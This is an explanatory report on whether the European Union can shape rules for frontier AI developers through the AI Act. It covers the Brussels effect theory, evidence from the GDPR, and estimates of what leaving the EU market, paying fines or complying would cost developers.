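# Can the European Union set rules for the most powerful AI services?

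## What is the claim about the EU and frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, from writing software to summarising contracts, and other companies can build it into their own products. The field moves quickly, so newer models may overtake a frontier model within a year.

Nearly all of these models come from outside the European Union, a bloc of 27 states with a single market and shared laws. The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai follow some months behind, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer. The EU's main contender is Mistral, a French company. IPS Journal's *Less hype, more power?* gives June 2026 market valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic,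 $850 billion for OpenAI and €11 billion for Mistral. Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5% and America's above 75%.

### Who sets the rules today

Developers of the most powerful AI services mostly set their own rules. They choose which tests to run before a release, which uses to forbid and when to hold a model back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. ECO's *A outra metade da “fronteira” da IA* notes that any such pact is weak because it binds only the companies that sign it, and each can leave at any time.

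The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal agencies rely on existing laws, and the government's AI risk management framework is voluntary, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). More than 28 states had passed some form of AI legislation of their own by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. The federal government can still act abruptly without such a statute. Its June 2026 export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models until the government withdrew it 18 days later.

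China has binding rules on AI. Columbia law professor Anu Bradford writes in *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) that, for example, generative AI tools there must not undermine state censorship and training data must not infringe intellectual property. The EU has gone furthest towards a single law for the whole field, though it builds very few of the models the law covers.

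### The EU's institutions and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws and supervises how governments and companies follow the laws that pass. Voters across the EU directly elect the European Parliament, while ministers from the national governments sit in the Council. Parliament and the Council amend each proposal and must both agree before it becomes law. The member states do most of the everyday enforcement through their own authorities and courts.

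The EU has departed from that pattern for general-purpose models, which the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises itself. The office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), much of the power to correct AI systems lies with bodies that most member states have yet to set up. These gaps should slow enforcement for, say, hiring software more than for frontier models.

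These bodies apply the AI Act. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that takes effect without national legislation and binds private companies as directly as governments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) contrasts EU regulations in this respect with other instruments of international law. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 after long negotiation, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict conditions on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document each model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties. The Act uses the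 term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against cyberattack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, developers had the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how they can show compliance. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026, in Arabic). A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, but the enforcement powers over general-purpose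 models took effect on schedule.

### The argument and its critics

When the Council approved the Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard" for AI regulation. The phrase appears in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* as a specimen of EU self-congratulation, but there is an argument behind it:

1. The EU market is too valuable to leave. A developer that wants European customers will accept EU rules sooner than withdraw.
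2. EU institutions can write rules for frontier models, check whether developers follow them, and enforce them.
3. The values behind the rules, among them fundamental rights, the rule of law and independent regulators, make the rules legitimate and win them followers abroad.
4. So the EU can shape the rules for frontier AI, even though others build almost all of the models.

The EU has bargaining power because it can withhold access to its market, and its institutions turn that power into particular demands. If developers were willing to leave, the law would not bind the ones that matter, and if the institutions fell short, developers would stay but comply only on paper. The appeal to values matters less, because without it the EU could still govern the AI services sold in Europe, though it might be alone in doing so. The argument also depends on the United States neither forcing the Commission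 to drop its rules nor keeping the best models for itself, which the EU does not control.

Bradford is the best-known defender of this claim. She coined the term Brussels effect for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other governments copy them. In The Salt Lake Tribune she argued that Washington can remove the rules at home but not abroad, so American companies that want foreign customers must still follow foreign law. She wrote that for AI the effect "could at least partly hold", but only if Europe withstands American pressure and its own second thoughts.

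Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, told Taiwanese reporters that every company wants a place in such a large market and will eventually adjust its core models to EU rules (聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*). Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in September 2026 that the Act gives Europe standing to lead international work on the dangers of advanced AI. OMFIF's *Europe's AI moment* (2026) makes the values argument that governments and businesses want AI that will not expose them to unpredictable legal risk, and that over time they will look for partners with dependable institutions.

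Critics dispute different parts of the claim. Norman Lewis of the think tank MCC Brussels questions the EU's market power. In Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit*, he writes that the EU's distinctive power is "merely the power to regulate technologies built by others", and that it lasts only as long as the foreign firms stay. Bertin Martens, Mariniello's colleague at Bruegel, doubts that EU institutions can keep up. He told the same reporters that what worked six months ago may not apply today, and that legislation cannot change that fast. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that fines and audits require leverage over the company, which Europe no longer has because it depends on American chips, cloud services and models. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* contends that the Act combines so many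 kinds of rules that even EU lawyers struggle to parse it, which makes it a poor text for other countries to copy.

Some of the disagreement is about what the EU needs besides law. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) argues that Europe also needs an ambitious industrial policy to be credible as a regulator, since without one its rules may look like bureaucratic overreach. David Timis (2026) writes in *From Regulatory Superpower to Innovation Engine*, "Regulation without innovation is not leadership". Von der Leyen has conceded part of this. She said on 30 November 2026 that if Europe has to rely on foreign AI, its progress will be "at the mercy of others", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists on European AI policy in repeated rounds and found them divided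 over whether the Brussels effect would carry EU AI rules abroad.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

Part of the quarrel comes from the verb "shape", which can cover claims of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that the EU influences developers, meaning that they take its wishes into account for any reason, such as legal caution, customers' questions or a wish to look responsible. Evidence of this is easy to find. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined almost 3,000 companies worldwide and found that nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But mentioning the Act in a disclosure takes very little effort, and the article, which generally defends the Act, says that influence "is not the same as impact".

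A larger claim is that the EU can contest another government's rules, or its lack of them, by offering an alternative. A developer that must comply with EU rules cannot rely on permissive US rules alone, and legislators in California or South Korea can borrow from the EU's text. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in September 2026 that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. If she is right, the EU is not alone in its approach, but it is harder to say whether the EU caused the US changes, because American judges and state legislators have their own reasons for acting.

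The strongest claim is that the EU has regulatory competence, meaning the legal authority and practical ability to find out what a developer does, judge it, and make it change. EU lawyers use "competence" more narrowly, for a power that the EU treaties confer. Regulatory competence requires such a power and also the practical ability to use it. European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* makes a similar distinction when it urges Europe to move from exporting regulation to "exercising genuine governance". The EU could inspire laws on several continents and still not know whether a developer had tested the model it sells in Europe, or it could govern its own market strictly while no other government followed.

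### Five tests of competence

The EU's competence can be partial. For example, it might clearly cover a chatbot on sale in Madrid but not a model that never leaves a laboratory in California. Five tests help determine what it covers.

1. Legal authority. Some EU body must have the power to make the demand in question. The treaties let the EU regulate products in its single market but leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act accordingly stops short of military uses.

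2. Reach. The power must extend to the particular model and company. The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer has its seat. Internal research models and tests before a release generally fall outside it, however, as Stijn Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, observes, and dangerous behaviour can appear at that stage.

3. Ability to verify. The AI Office must be able to find out whether a developer's account of its model is true, which takes staff, technical skill and access. ECO gives a discouraging verdict on this point: Brussels can already demand outside evaluations, but it lacks the people to carry them out.

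4. Readiness to sanction. The Commission must be willing to penalise a powerful company, and the penalty must hold. For general-purpose models the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A maximum on paper proves little. Ireland's data protection regulator has yet to collect more than €2.8 billion in fines from Meta under the EU's privacy law, according to *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, while the company fights in court. Appeals are part of the rule of law, so an unpaid fine is not in itself a failure, but a developer can reasonably discount a penalty that is years away.

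5. Effect on conduct. The developer must do something because of the rule that it would not otherwise have done. This is the hardest test to apply, since it calls for a comparison with a world in which the rule does not exist. If Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators because Amodei and Altman think it prudent, they may satisfy part of the Act without the Act having changed anything. A test that a company ran only after the AI Office asked for it would be better evidence, as would a safeguard that appeared first, or only, in the European version of a product.

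## How does a large market let the EU set rules for foreign companies?

A company outside Europe does not have to follow EU law in what it sells at home. It may do so anyway, because it wants European customers and making one product is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford developed this observation into a theory in the article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), and a 2020 book.

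One of Bradford's examples is REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would comply with REACH, wherever it was sold. The EU had not signed a treaty or threatened the American government to bring this about. Bradford writes that companies in Dow's position face "involuntary incentives". They would often prefer a different rule, but complying costs them less than giving up their European sales.

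Parts of Bradford's theory are older. David Vogel described a "California effect" in 1995, in which companies that sell in California must meet its strict standards, and many then find it cheapest to apply them to everything they make. Daniel Drezner (2005) argued that when the great powers agree on a standard, the rest of the world converges on it, and when they disagree, rival standards compete for followers. David Bach and Abraham Newman (2007) stressed institutions, since a government can force companies to adjust only if it can shut out those that break its rules. Bradford combined market size and institutions with three other conditions. Unlike Drezner, she argued that if all five hold, the stricter rule wins even while the great powers disagree, because companies adopt it without waiting for their governments.

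### The five conditions

A large market gives the EU influence over foreign companies, but the strength of that influence depends on how much a company sells in the EU compared with elsewhere, and on what it would cost to adjust. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, had hardly any effect on American carmakers because they sold virtually no cars in the EU. Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which had many European customers, did adjust.

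A large market gives a jurisdiction little influence over foreign companies without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise, staff, money and legal powers to write and enforce rules. Bradford gives the example of Asia's fast-growing economies, which in 2014 had the customers but, in her judgement, had not yet developed the institutions. The EU's own capacity is greatest in trade and competition policy, which are central to the single market, and weakest in foreign and security policy. Frontier AI involves both areas, since a chatbot is a product for sale and the same model may also be useful for cyberattacks.

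The EU's rules must also be the strictest, because a product that meets the strictest standard will usually meet looser ones too. After the Enron scandal, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, widely seen as the toughest law on corporate governance, so the EU could not set the global standard in that field. On corporate tax, the member states could not agree on strict rules. Ireland, with a rate of 12.5%, opposed common rules that France, with a rate of 34%, supported. Bradford traces the EU's usual strictness partly to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has measured the risk. If two governments are each stricter on a different point, a company that sells a single product worldwide may have to follow a combination of rules tougher than either government's.

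Strict rules backfire if what they regulate can move elsewhere. Consumers seldom leave Europe to escape a product-safety law, so a company must either comply or lose them. Capital moves more easily, so if the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could take their business to other financial centres. Bradford calls consumer markets "inelastic" because consumers rarely leave, and she thinks the EU owes much of its power to its focus on them.

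These four conditions are enough to make foreign companies obey EU rules inside Europe. For the rules to spread beyond Europe, a company must also find it impossible or too expensive to treat Europe separately, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell, another American company, although the US authorities had cleared it. The companies could not merge elsewhere and remain separate in Europe. Often the obstacle is economic, as it was for Dow, or for Estée Lauder, which uses a single safety standard for 95% of its production. It can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected from Europeans.

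EU rules do not spread abroad this way when companies can easily treat Europe as a separate market. Film distributors, for example, separate markets with region codes on DVDs, and an employer can follow European labour law in Europe and looser rules at home. Bradford also recognised that companies that cannot separate their markets now might be able to later, since strict rules give them a reason to develop the technology to do so.

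People often confuse this last condition with the EU's power as a whole. A developer that sells a compliant model in Europe and a different one in the United States avoids the Brussels effect, but it still obeys EU law where that law applies. The first four conditions matter most for the EU's power to regulate AI services in Europe.

Three of the five conditions are political choices. The EU can build up its regulators, write strict rules and apply them to things that cannot easily move abroad, but it has much less control over its share of the world market or how engineers build a product. Bradford adds that the EU wanted common rules mainly to keep differing national laws from breaking up the single market, not to govern the world. The Commission often found it easier to raise lax states to a high standard than to persuade strict ones to lower theirs. In 2014 she thought that other governments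 could do little about the EU's global influence, and that divisions within the EU would be the main check on its power.

### De facto and de jure effects

The Brussels effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules where no law requires it, and de jure when other governments copy those rules. Bradford argues that the first can lead to the second through lobbying, because a company that has already paid to meet EU standards has reason to want its home government to impose them on domestic rivals that do not export. Bradford adds that governments often do not go on to adopt the rules.

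Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found little support for the lobbying step. They write that it is common with American and Californian rules, but that researchers had demonstrated it for only one EU measure, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They describe three other routes to a de jure effect. A government may copy an EU text because it seems well made, or the EU may promote its approach in international bodies or attach conditions to trade. All three can happen without any company changing a product, so a foreign law that resembles the EU's is not evidence that companies have changed their conduct.

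A foreign law's resemblance to an EU law does not prove that the EU was the cause, because governments facing the same problem may arrive at similar answers. Even in privacy, some scholars attribute the worldwide spread of European-style laws to an older treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation based in Strasbourg, and call this a "Strasbourg effect".

### The evidence from data protection

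The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, is the usual proof that the theory works for digital services. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Among other things, it gives those people the right to have their data erased or to take it to another service. The GDPR seems to meet all of Bradford's conditions, including the last, because companies must collect data before they can use it, and running two separate systems for handling it is expensive.

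Some companies extended the GDPR's protections beyond Europe. Google and Facebook introduced new privacy policies worldwide. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply, and other multinationals put similar pressure on Australian software firms that had no European customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to erasure and the right to move their data. Others treated Europeans differently. When WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, made users accept new privacy terms in January 2021, some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

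Examples like these can support either side, and the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter objected that most writers on the subject had relied on "little more than anecdotes". Writing on ProMarket, he called the worldwide changes at Google and Facebook outliers. *Cost-Based California Effects*, his test of the theory, tracked changes in the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages over two years, starting in November 2017. "Cost-based" refers to Bradford's central mechanism, in which a company applies the strict rule everywhere because two versions cost more than one. Frankenreiter found that most US online services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. EU law therefore had only a limited effect on how these services operated, and the cost of running two versions was less of an obstacle than most people had assumed.

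The main reply comes from *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), which found a different result: 75% of the firms in its sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites. According to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, many firms had rewritten their American policies in ways that seemed to imply compliance with the GDPR, for instance by promising to tell users about security breaches. The 75% figure may conflict less with the earlier result than it appears to, since a single policy can contain a section that applies only to Europeans.

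Even so, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's findings only partly support Bradford's explanation. They found no evidence that firms extended the protections because they feared penalties if the American policy turned out to cover EU residents. Firms with a physical presence in the EU were more likely to extend the protections, and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance staff carry norms and resources across borders. If they are right, a developer with a large office in Dublin or Paris may bring European practices home for reasons largely unrelated to the cost of a second version.

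Websites may not follow their privacy policies, so other researchers have measured what the sites do. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* examines the requests that websites send to outside technology firms, many of which place cookies that track users across the web. Within six months after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut the number of such firms they used. Sites outside the EU with no European audience did so too, although the law did not apply to them.

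In a later comparison across ten countries, researchers visited the same popular websites from computers in places including Germany, Spain, Brazil, India and California. On a shared list of 525 sites, users in the EU still encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. Most of the reduction came in the two jurisdictions where regulators bring cases.

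Comparing websites before and after a law can make other changes look like the law's effect. Comparing countries at one moment avoids that problem but cannot show how far tracking had already fallen everywhere. Together, the studies suggest that the GDPR changed some conduct worldwide, and that Europeans still received clearly more protection than anyone else. This is weaker than the popular version of the Brussels effect, but it is fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that the EU can change what foreign companies do to people in Europe, at least where regulators enforce the law.

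### A forecast for AI, made before ChatGPT

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Siegmann was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They worked from the Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

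They begin with two decisions that a company must make. It first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too or to keep a separate one. It will sell the EU version everywhere when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the revenue that the EU version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the recurring cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version that ignores EU rules. F is the one-off cost of making the separate version meet other countries' laws, and D is the cost of building and maintaining two products. The one-off cost of complying with EU law appears on neither side because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. For simplicity, they assume that a product that satisfies the EU satisfies everyone else.

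As an invented example, suppose a chatbot would earn €95 million outside Europe in its EU version and €100 million in a looser one, with V and F at zero. If maintaining a second version costs €20 million, the company is better off selling the EU version everywhere. If a filter that recognises European users makes a second version possible for €1 million, the company will keep both.

Whether a company changes its product worldwide or only in Europe therefore depends largely on how deep in the product the EU requires the change. Siegmann and Anderljung use "early forking" to mean splitting a product near the start of development, for example by training a second model on different data. Early forks are expensive and so favour a single global product, while late forks are cheap. When the rules on driver assistance were revised in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe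 and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company could just as easily show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a machine.

On this reasoning they expected parts of the draft to spread and others to stay in Europe:

| Part of the 2021 draft | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other products already under EU safety law | Likely | Makers sell one device globally, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
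| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depends on whether the final law covers them and whether compliance affects training |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | International platforms are hard to split, though employers may want regional versions |
| Remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Buyers may see EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Labels on chatbots and deepfakes | Weakly | Cheap to add, but also cheap to add only in Europe |
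| Credit scoring, policing, public services | Unlikely | Markets are mostly national or regional |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Unlikely | The bans apply mainly to governments |

The forecast also varied by type of duty. A company can set up one risk-management system and use it everywhere, and once it has written technical documentation, it has little reason not to share it with customers elsewhere. Work on accuracy and security may improve the underlying model for all users. Human oversight can require more staff as the number of customers grows, so extending it abroad is an ongoing cost. Rules on training data could push companies toward a single global model, because they force changes early in development. But the draft also called for data suited to the place of use, and a strict reading of that would require companies to train separate European models.

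Siegmann and Anderljung were cautious about general-purpose models, which they called foundation models. They thought developers might come to follow the rules for high-risk uses because the final law required it, because business customers demanded it by contract, because it helped their reputation, or because they wanted to sell for those uses themselves. But they also noted that a developer could avoid the duties attached to such uses by forbidding them. For example, OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, barred customers from using it to help decide who is eligible for credit or jobs.

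They doubted that the GDPR was a good guide for AI. Privacy rules affect data collection, an early step that is costly to duplicate, whereas companies can meet many AI rules by adjusting models after training. They also warned that if the Act covered research and development as well as products on the market, the research would probably leave Europe.

The Act changed after the paper was written. Its final text places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, so they can no longer avoid these duties by ruling out certain uses. Most of the paper's other predictions are still untested because the high-risk rules have been delayed. The delay is longest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the group for which the predictions were most confident.

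Applying their method to the rules for frontier models gives mixed results. A developer tests a model's dangerous capabilities once, and the results apply wherever it sells the model. Once it publishes a summary of training content in Europe, people everywhere can read it. Training is so expensive that few developers would want to train a second model for one region. But a developer can easily vary filters, features and release dates by country. Under the theory, European demands for testing and documentation should therefore have more effect outside Europe than demands about what a chatbot may do for its users.

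### Regulators that learn from each other

In Bradford's account, one government sets the rule and others follow or resist. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin offer another model, called experimentalist governance. In this model, several governments face the same problem, none knows which rules will work, and no central authority decides. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* applies this model to the AI Act and finds that it fits better than Bradford's, while treating the two theories as points on a spectrum.

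The GDPR and the EU's rules on online hate speech relied heavily on a few global platforms that companies could not easily divide by country. The article argues that AI applications are different because they resemble plug-ins. A customer can replace one model with another, a carmaker or software firm often adapts the model to local needs, and a provider can easily offer different versions in different countries. This describes AI applications better than frontier models, which only a few developers produce for the whole world. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that a market with few sellers makes a global standard more likely, since none of them loses business to a rival if all adopt it.

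The other reason is that a foreign parliament would find the Act itself hard to copy whole. Most of the Act prescribes procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later. It also divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, and it is unclear which will matter more. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. Companies, academics and civil society then helped write the codes of practice, and the companies brought experience from markets outside Europe. A foreign parliament could still borrow pieces of the Act, as the EU may borrow from others.

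Alex Engler expected the AI Act to have a global but very uneven effect, because some companies could separate their European business or push back against strict enforcement. Ugo Pagallo thinks the text is too ambiguous, and AI is changing too fast, for the Act to become a model. Marco Almada and Anca Radu suggest that the Act might spread and do harm, because it tries to protect fundamental rights with tools designed for product safety.

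Which theory is right affects what the EU should expect from developers. If Bradford is right, the wish to sell in Europe can be enough to make a developer change a frontier model, whatever other governments think. If regulators mainly learn from each other, a developer may adopt a safeguard worldwide only once the governments of several large markets ask for something similar. Until then, the EU would have to rely on its own inspections and penalties, which would mainly protect people in Europe.

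## Is the EU market too valuable for AI developers to leave?

How much frontier developers would accept to keep their European customers depends on what they earn in the EU. Their worldwide revenue is known from company disclosures or press reports, but they do not publish the EU share, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

### How big the European market is

The EU produced about 18% of the world's output in 2025, measured at market exchange rates. World output was $118.2 trillion, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and the EU's output was roughly $21 trillion. The EU's share is closer to 14% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The 18% figure is the better guide for an American company, which counts its sales in dollars.

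The best count of users comes from disclosures required by another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms publish their average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI does so for ChatGPT's search function. The average was 11.2 million for the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*). It had reached about 159 million by April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The latest figure, on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, or about two-fifths of the EU's population.

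This is harder to turn into a share of ChatGPT's users. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* (2026) puts ChatGPT's worldwide audience at roughly 1 billion a week, which would give the EU about 19%. But the European figure counts monthly users, which inflates the share, and only people who use search, which shrinks it. OpenAI also warns readers not to rely on the European figure for any purpose except the DSA. The evidence for the other two developers is thinner. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, but that total has no European breakdown. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports Anthropic's statement that nearly 80% of consumer use of its model Claude came from outside the United States, but that includes many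 countries outside Europe.

User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue, because most people who use ChatGPT pay little or nothing. Business customers matter more, and Europe's share of them looks smaller. TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* describes an OpenAI report on the tenth of its business customers that generate the most AI output per user. The EU has about 10% of these firms and North America has 65%. Between May and September, growth among such firms was 6.1-fold in the EU and 12.9-fold elsewhere.

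The revenue figures that exist are these:

| Developer | Worldwide revenue | What is public about Europe's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion in 2025; $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (both from press reports) | No revenue figure |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion in 2025; $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (both reported by the company) | Some part of the third or so that it earned outside the United States in 2025 (reported) |
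| Google | About $400 billion in 2025 for its parent, Alphabet (reported), with no separate total for AI | Europe, the Middle East and Africa brought in 29% of all Alphabet's sales in 2024 (reported) |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from leaked audited accounts, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. The quarterly figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's European revenue is hard to find. An Irish subsidiary has sold ChatGPT directly to EU users since February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland*, but OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 contain a balance sheet and no income statement.

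The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The EU therefore accounted for at most a little over a third, and surely much less, since the remainder also includes Britain, Japan, India, Canada and every other country. Europe's share does not seem to be growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew 11-fold in the year to March 2026, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026), while its worldwide revenue grew 12-fold in 2025.

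These clues suggest that each company gets between 10% and 20% of its revenue from the EU, though a company's own accounts could prove this estimate wrong.

### Leaving, paying or complying

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a realistic size given that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year. If the developer earns 20% of its turnover in the EU at a 40% margin, leaving would lose it €8 billion in sales and €3.2 billion in profit each year. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be €1.2 billion. Even if the developer paid that fine every year, it would still make €2 billion a year more by staying.

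Turnover cancels out of this comparison. A developer that pays the maximum fine every year does better by staying whenever

(EU share of revenue) × (margin on EU sales) > 3%

In the example, the left side is 8%. Leaving becomes the better choice only if the EU's share falls below 7.5% while the margin stays at 40%, or if the margin falls below 15% while the share stays at 20%.

The same numbers are less reassuring for the EU when a developer compares the fine with the cost of complying. If a rule would force it to drop a capability that earns €1.5 billion a year, a single fine of €1.2 billion is cheaper. Fines are also uncertain. A developer that expects a one-in-four chance of the maximum would value the threat at €300 million, or less if it expects years of appeals. Documentation and safety tests probably cost far less than that, so the fine is a reasonable incentive to do them, but a weak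 incentive to make a model less useful to paying customers. Choosing the fine is still risky, because paying it does not entitle the company to continue breaking the rule, and the Commission can open another case.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market. For the developer in the example, total exclusion would cost €3.2 billion for every year it lasted, with no cap, and the losses would start at once. OpenAI responded differently to an order and a fine in Italy. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and age checks, and reopened it within a month. When the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the company said it would appeal.

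Exclusion would also hurt Europeans, which makes the threat less believable. If the Commission cut off a service with 185.6 million monthly users, it would face complaints from voters and businesses in every member state. The Commission would find it easier to remove a single model and leave the developer's others on sale, but the developer would then lose less. If three-quarters of the European sales moved to its older models, the developer in the example would lose €800 million a year, less than the maximum fine.

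### The calculation with real figures

The margin is the hardest number in the formula to replace with a real one. It should count only the costs that would disappear along with the European customers, chiefly the computing that answers their requests and the cost of selling to them. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating margin at −122% in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned. Using that figure would wrongly make leaving Europe look profitable, because it includes the cost of training OpenAI's next model, which the company would have to do whether or not Europeans could use it.

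No developer publishes that margin, but Anthropic's can be estimated from its filing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, which leaves about 42% of revenue. That figure understates the margin because it deducts the cost of training computing that Anthropic would need anyway. It also overstates the margin because it leaves out the cloud companies' share, which Reuters estimates at about 16 cents of each dollar that Anthropic sold through them in 2025, when 47% of its sales went that way. With both corrections, 40% is a fair guess and may be low. Operating margins are a lower bound because they also deduct costs that would remain if Anthropic left the EU. Anthropic's was 8% in the second quarter, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*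 (2026). In the third quarter it was −3%, or 15% without stock pay and charitable donations.

If Anthropic's fourth quarter merely equals its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion. What it would lose each year by leaving the EU then depends on the two unknowns:

| EU share of revenue | Annual loss at a 40% margin | Annual loss at a 15% margin |
|---|---|---|
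| 10% | $2.0 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 20% | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 33% (about the ceiling) | $6.6 billion | $2.5 billion |

At a 40% profit margin, staying in the EU is more profitable than leaving in every row of the table, even if the developer pays the maximum fine every year. At a 15% margin, whether staying is more profitable depends on the EU's share of the developer's revenue. When that share is 20%, leaving costs as much as paying the fine.

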